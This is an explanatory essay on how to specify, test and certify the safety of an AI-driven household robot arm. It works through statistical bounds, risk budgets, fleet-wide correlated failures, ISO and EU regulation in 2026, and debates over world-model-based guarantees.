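| Specification | always₀₋₂₀ (d ≥ 10 or v ≤ 1) and eventually₁₉₋₂₀ (s ≥ 0) | Two testers can watch the same recording and disagree about whether it shows a violation |
| Operating conditions | Home kitchens, one seated adult, mugs up to 400 g | The developer can dismiss any failure as an unusual scene |
| Random factors | Scenes, sensor errors, the policy's noise | The probability has no defined meaning |
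| Worst-case factors | Any human movement up to 1 metre per second | A buyer may assume protection from someone who lunges |
| Horizon | One run of 20 seconds | A buyer may take a risk per run for a risk per year, 7,300 times too low |
| Probability | 0.999 for the distance, 0.97 for the tray | "95% confidence" could describe a robot that usually fails |
| Confidence | 95% for both bounds together | The figures could come from a handful of lucky runs |
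| Versions | Policy weights, filter, arm and sensors | The developer can change the robot and keep the certificate |
| Monitoring and expiry | Touch sensors on the arm, 12 months | The claim outlives the conditions that supported it |

The distance clause differs from the original one because no robot can stay 10 cm away from someone who walks up to it. The new clause permits a smaller distance if no part of the arm moves faster than v = 1 cm per second. A limit of zero would not work because speed sensors are noisy and rarely read exactly zero. Distance measurements also have errors, so if the test cameras are accurate to 0.5 cm, the testers should require a measured distance of at least 10.5 cm whenever any part of the arm moves faster than v.

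When rules can conflict, the specification also needs to rank them. *Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a report on a panel of engineers at an automotive congress, mentions a car that has to cross a double yellow line to avoid a hazard. For the mug robot, a rule against spilling could conflict with the distance rule, because hard braking can throw hot water over the rim.

*Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) proposes standard documents that contain much of the same information, plus the robot's fallback behaviour and known limitations. The mug certificate might state that the arm stops and waits if its sensors fail, and that the sensors cannot detect a child below the edge of the table.

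The version entry has to be precise enough for an outsider to verify. Ammann points out in *Safeguarded AI* that people who did not produce a proof need good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and the filter's code, and the robot could check its own files against that fingerprint each time it starts.

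### Combining the filter's proof with test runs

Suppose the filter treats the person as 10 cm larger in every direction. Its proof then covers the distance clause in every run in which the sensors detect the person, within the position error and delay that the proof allows. A distance violation can happen only if detection fails, so

P(distance violation) ≤ P(detection failure)

Test runs can bound the probability on the right. The testers track the person with a separate measuring system, such as cameras that follow markers on the person's clothes, and record a failure whenever the robot's own sensors miss the person or misplace them by more than the permitted error. After 3,688 independent runs without a failure, they can state with 97.5% confidence that detection fails in less than 0.1% of runs. The proof also assumes that nobody moves faster than 1 metre per second. If the testers also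 count faster movements as failures, the same bound covers both kinds of failure together.

These runs can also bound the probability of completing the task. If the mug is on the tray on time in 3,600 of the 3,688 runs, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the success probability is about 97%, again at 97.5% confidence. Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so both are right with at least 95% confidence, even though they come from the same runs. If both are right, the whole formula holds with probability at least 1 − 0.001 − 0.03 = 0.969.

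Testing the distance clause directly would also take 3,688 clean runs, so the proof saves work only once the developer releases new weights. The tray tests and any direct distance tests then have to start again, but the detection results remain valid as long as the new policy doesn't affect what the sensors can see. An arm that takes a different route may block a camera's view of the person, so the sensors should be out of the arm's way. Detection tests are also safer, because people can walk around an arm that carries an empty mug.

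The bound is cautious, since detection often fails when the arm is nowhere near the person. Multiplying the rates of failed detection and unsafe motion would give a lower figure, but this requires evidence that the two failures are independent. If detection fails in 0.1% of runs and the policy heads too close in 5%, the product is 0.005%. The real rate could be higher, because someone crouching behind the table may cause both failures.

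Monitoring after the sale is harder because a household has no second measuring system. Touch sensors on the arm would reveal only the detection failures that end in contact. A robot at the 0.1% limit averages about seven detection failures in a year of 7,300 runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of 13 or more is below 4%, so 13 known failures in a year would be a reasonable threshold for withdrawing the certificate. But if the touch sensors reveal only one failure in ten, a robot with 100 failures a year would usually stay below that threshold.

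### A risk budget for all the housework

At 20 mugs a day, a limit of 0.1% per run allows about seven distance violations a year. Suppose a household would accept only one violation every ten years across all of the robot's tasks. Engineers can divide this budget of 0.1 expected violations a year among the tasks, because expected numbers add up whether or not the violations are independent.

Suppose the robot serves 7,300 mugs a year, wipes the table 1,095 times and puts away laundry 365 times. If the limit is the same for every run, each run's limit is 0.1/8,760, or about one in 88,000. Showing that the robot meets this limit at 97.5% confidence takes about 323,000 clean runs for each task, or 970,000 in total.

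Giving the rarer tasks a looser limit reduces the total number of test runs, which is smallest when each task's share of the budget is proportional to the square root of its runs per year. The mug then gets 62% of the budget, the table 24% and the laundry 14%, and the total falls to about 700,000 runs, which is still 80 years of housework for one robot. A shared filter could reduce the total further, because one series of detection tests can serve every task in which people are equally easy to detect. Laundry may need its own series, since a bedsheet can hide someone from the sensors.

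The allowed chance of error also has to be split across the tasks. If three bounds each have 97.5% confidence, the confidence that all three are right is only guaranteed to be at least 92.5%. To reach 95% for the set, the engineer has to test each task at about 98.3% confidence.

A touched sleeve and a scald count equally under a single budget. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes an alternative, the societal risk curve, which limits the yearly frequency of harmful events of each magnitude. A household might accept one light touch a year, one bruise in 100 years and one serious burn in 100,000 years. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit and colleagues, 2026) also calls for safety measures that separate failures by severity.

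### The same weights in 10,000 homes

If 10,000 robots each average the maximum allowed 0.1 violations a year, there will be about 1,000 violations a year in total. If the violations are independent, the yearly total will almost always be between 900 and 1,100.

Now suppose the only cause of violations is a faulty update, which reaches the fleet in one year out of ten and makes every robot violate its specification once before the company withdraws it. Each home still averages 0.1 violations a year, but all 10,000 violations happen in the same year. The robots in the two fleets could have identical certificates, so a regulator or an insurer needs a second figure, such as the probability that more than 100 robots violate the specification in one week.

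The company can limit the damage by sending each update to 100 homes first. Those robots complete 3,688 runs in less than two days. But the runs come from only 100 kitchens, so they are not independent draws from all kitchens, and two days of runs in July will not test the detector on winter coats.

Shared causes also limit the benefit of a second detector in the same robot. If two detectors each fail once in 1,000 runs and 2% of those failures affect both, perhaps because a coat is covering them, both fail in about 21 runs in a million. If their failures were independent, both would fail in about one run in a million. The second detector therefore reduces the risk by a factor of 48 instead of 1,000.

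### What a performance level measures

Engineers already use failure probabilities to rate safety equipment. Their field, functional safety, deals with control systems whose failure could injure someone. ISO 13849, a standard for machinery, defines performance levels from a to e, with e the strictest. Level d corresponds to between one dangerous failure per 10 million hours and one per million hours.

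The level applies to a safety function, which is a specific protective action such as stopping the arm when someone opens a gate. A dangerous failure is one that prevents this action when it is needed. Engineers calculate the rate of dangerous failures from component reliability, the use of duplicate channels, the share of faults the system detects itself, and the precautions against failures with a shared cause.

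An hour contains 180 mug runs of 20 seconds each, so level d allows at most about six dangerous failures in a billion runs. The certificate's limit of 0.1% per run corresponds to 0.18 detection failures per hour of motion, which is 180,000 times the upper limit of level d. So if the brakes and the filter's computer meet level d, nearly all of the risk that the certificate allows comes from perception rather than from hardware failures.

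A performance level does not measure how often a policy makes wrong decisions. A VLA can choose a bad route, or a neural network can classify a person under a blanket as a cushion, even when no hardware has failed. Calculations from component failure rates leave out these errors, so testing would have to cover them. Showing by testing alone that their rate is below one per million hours takes about three million failure-free hours at 95% confidence. A fleet of 10,000 mug robots, each in motion for 400 seconds a day, would need more than seven years to accumulate those hours.

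A designer can avoid much of this problem by giving the filter a conventional sensor, such as a laser scanner that responds to any object in its path. Engineers can rate the scanner's hardware in the usual way, and it doesn't have to recognise people. But the arm will also stop for a cat or a newly placed chair.

### Standards and law in late 2026

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, ISO 3691-4 covers driverless trucks, and ISO 13482 covers service robots. MTA's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, a notice about a proposed standard, describes a gap between these standards, and industrial humanoids fall into it. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, ISO 3691-4 excludes machines that have to balance actively, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial workplaces.

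ISO 25785-1 is meant to fill that gap. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft. ZDNet Korea reported in February on a talk by Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3. She said that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard and aimed to publish it around May 2028. These robots need their own standard because they can fall when they lose power, so an ordinary emergency stop may create a new danger. The standard covers only industrial settings, so a humanoid that carries hot drinks at home will need a different one.

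The new edition of ISO 13482 may be closer to publication. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a September summary of a guide for the trade press, puts it at the final approval stage. ISO had not yet published any of the five texts relevant to humanoids and legged robots that the guide reviewed. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), a draft Chinese government guideline calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading robots' capabilities.

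The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until this summer, many robots with AI safety components were also due to come under the high-risk rules of the AI Act. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, called the overlap between the two laws confusing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since changed both laws. As EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains, the AI Act's technical duties for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery.

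Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the change exempts AI safety components from strict requirements even though their failure can kill a worker. Before the change took effect, the testing company Intertek expected in *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* that the duties would return through delegated acts, which are detailed rules under the Machinery Regulation. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) says the level of protection is supposed to remain equivalent. Whether it does will depend largely on what the delegated acts require.

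A manufacturer normally shows compliance by following harmonised standards, which create a legal presumption that the machine meets the requirements. According to Taylor Wessing, standards written for the AI Act can serve this purpose until machinery-specific ones exist. Where no harmonised standards exist yet, manufacturers have to base their risk assessments on current technical standards and the state of science and technology.

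The mug certificate could be part of such an assessment. The brake rating and the filter proof resemble evidence that safety engineers already use. The detection bound and the 97% for the tray are less familiar, and an assessor would probably have to decide case by case whether they are good enough. Perlo and colleagues argue that current robot rules are poorly suited to machines that act autonomously and keep learning, and recommend mandatory testing and certification. Standards also change slowly. Franklin said that ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, while a developer can replace a policy's weights overnight.

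### Can a model of the physical world support a guarantee?

Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to provide quantitative guarantees, an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. A guarantee consists of a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves or bounds how well the system meets the specification within the model. The mug robot's filter has the same three parts in its equations for the arm, its distance rule and its check before each movement. Neither approach requires anyone to understand the large network itself.

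They compare the state of AI with the history of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. Because human behaviour is too complex to predict accurately, they suggest modelling a set of possible behaviours and verifying the specification for each one. The certificate's limit of 1 metre per second defines such a set.

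The guarantee can also allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, Dalrymple and colleagues multiply the guarantee by (1 − ε)ⁿ. For 200 steps and an ε of 0.000005, the factor is 0.999. But someone has to establish ε, and it again takes about 3,000 test runs without an error to show that the model holds throughout a run with probability 0.999.

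Sceptics object that a proof is about equations, and no equations completely describe the world where the harm happens. No drone on sale today comes with a proof that it will never crash. In an online discussion of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, one critic thought that building a sufficiently predictive world model by hand was very likely unworkable, even with vast help from AI. Making the model more cautious would not solve the problem, because if it can't be used to separate safe actions from dangerous ones, every action would have to be forbidden. For example, if the model allowed the person to appear anywhere at any moment, the arm could never move.

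A defender replied that the model has to predict only the quantities in the specification, just as engineers can prove that a bridge will withstand an earthquake of a given strength without modelling the whole climate. The critic answered that those quantities can depend on almost anything else in the world.

In the mug example, the defender's reply works for the distance clause. The proof needs the arm's mechanics, the sensor errors and a limit on how fast people move, but not the reason someone leans forward. The tray clause is closer to the critic's description, because whether the mug arrives upright depends on a wet handle, a crumb on the tray and the policy's response to thousands of pixels. So a proof is realistic for the distance clause, but for now only a statistical bound is realistic for the tray clause.

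The paper's answer to the sceptics is that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit. An assessor then has something definite to check, but the beliefs may still be false, and a buyer who sees "0.999" may never read the assumptions behind it.

The British research agency ARIA has funded a programme to develop these ideas, with Dalrymple as its first director. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he wrote that the programme was widening its focus from the control of physical systems to areas such as software and hardware verification, because AI had progressed faster than he expected and results come sooner in information technology. In May 2026, Ammann, now the programme's director, wrote that it had moved £18 million from training specialised AI to building verification tools. She also thought countries were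 less likely to agree soon to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers". The programme's initial focus is now cybersecurity, so it may produce verified software long before it has evidence about robots near people. These changes do not show that models of the physical world have failed.

### Assurance that continues after the sale

Zheng and colleagues argue that reliability is a continuing process rather than a "one-time certification outcome". They propose testing for failures that a proof missed, monitoring deployed robots for broken assumptions, and using the results of both to revise the specification, tests and proofs. Li and colleagues similarly recommend combining several kinds of evidence with clearly defined operating limits instead of trying to prove perfect performance, because nobody can list every situation in advance.

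A company that keeps revising its claims may never commit to one that a customer could hold it to. Certificates with a date and an expiry solve this, because each is a fixed claim while it lasts. But frequent renewal makes it more likely that at least one certificate is wrong. If a company issues a new certificate every month, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong certificate in a year is 46% when the errors are independent. The company therefore has to divide its permitted error among the renewals, as it does among tasks.

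### Hazards that nobody has written down

Sinha and colleagues accept that formal methods work well for physical safety, such as avoiding collisions or limiting forces, but they are concerned about hazards that depend on what things mean. For example, a household robot has to know who is allergic to peanuts, that blueberries must be cut up for a one-year-old, and that blankets don't belong on space heaters. They consider it infeasible to list all such rules and extremely hard to define a state that includes everything the rules refer to.

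One reply is that a specification doesn't have to be a formula if someone can apply it to a recording. A panel could watch every test run and decide whether the robot did anything harmful. The results would bound the total probability of all hazards the panel can recognise, without anyone listing them first. A thousand different hazards that each occur once in a million runs add up to about one harmful run in 1,000, which a test series can detect even though each hazard is too rare to study separately.

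The panel's accuracy limits how high a probability its judgments can support. In the Toyota Research Institute's evaluation, reviewers judged only whether the robot had completed its task, yet the disagreement rate was still 2.3%. That is far larger than the 0.1% failure rate allowed by a claim of 99.9%.

The panel also sees only what happens before the recording ends. Sinha and colleagues note that these hazards often cause harm long after the mistake, and a 20-second recording of a blanket on a heater shows no fire. The testers could record for several hours, but 3,688 runs would then take far longer. They could instead count a blanket on a heater as a violation in itself, but then someone has to think of that hazard before the test.
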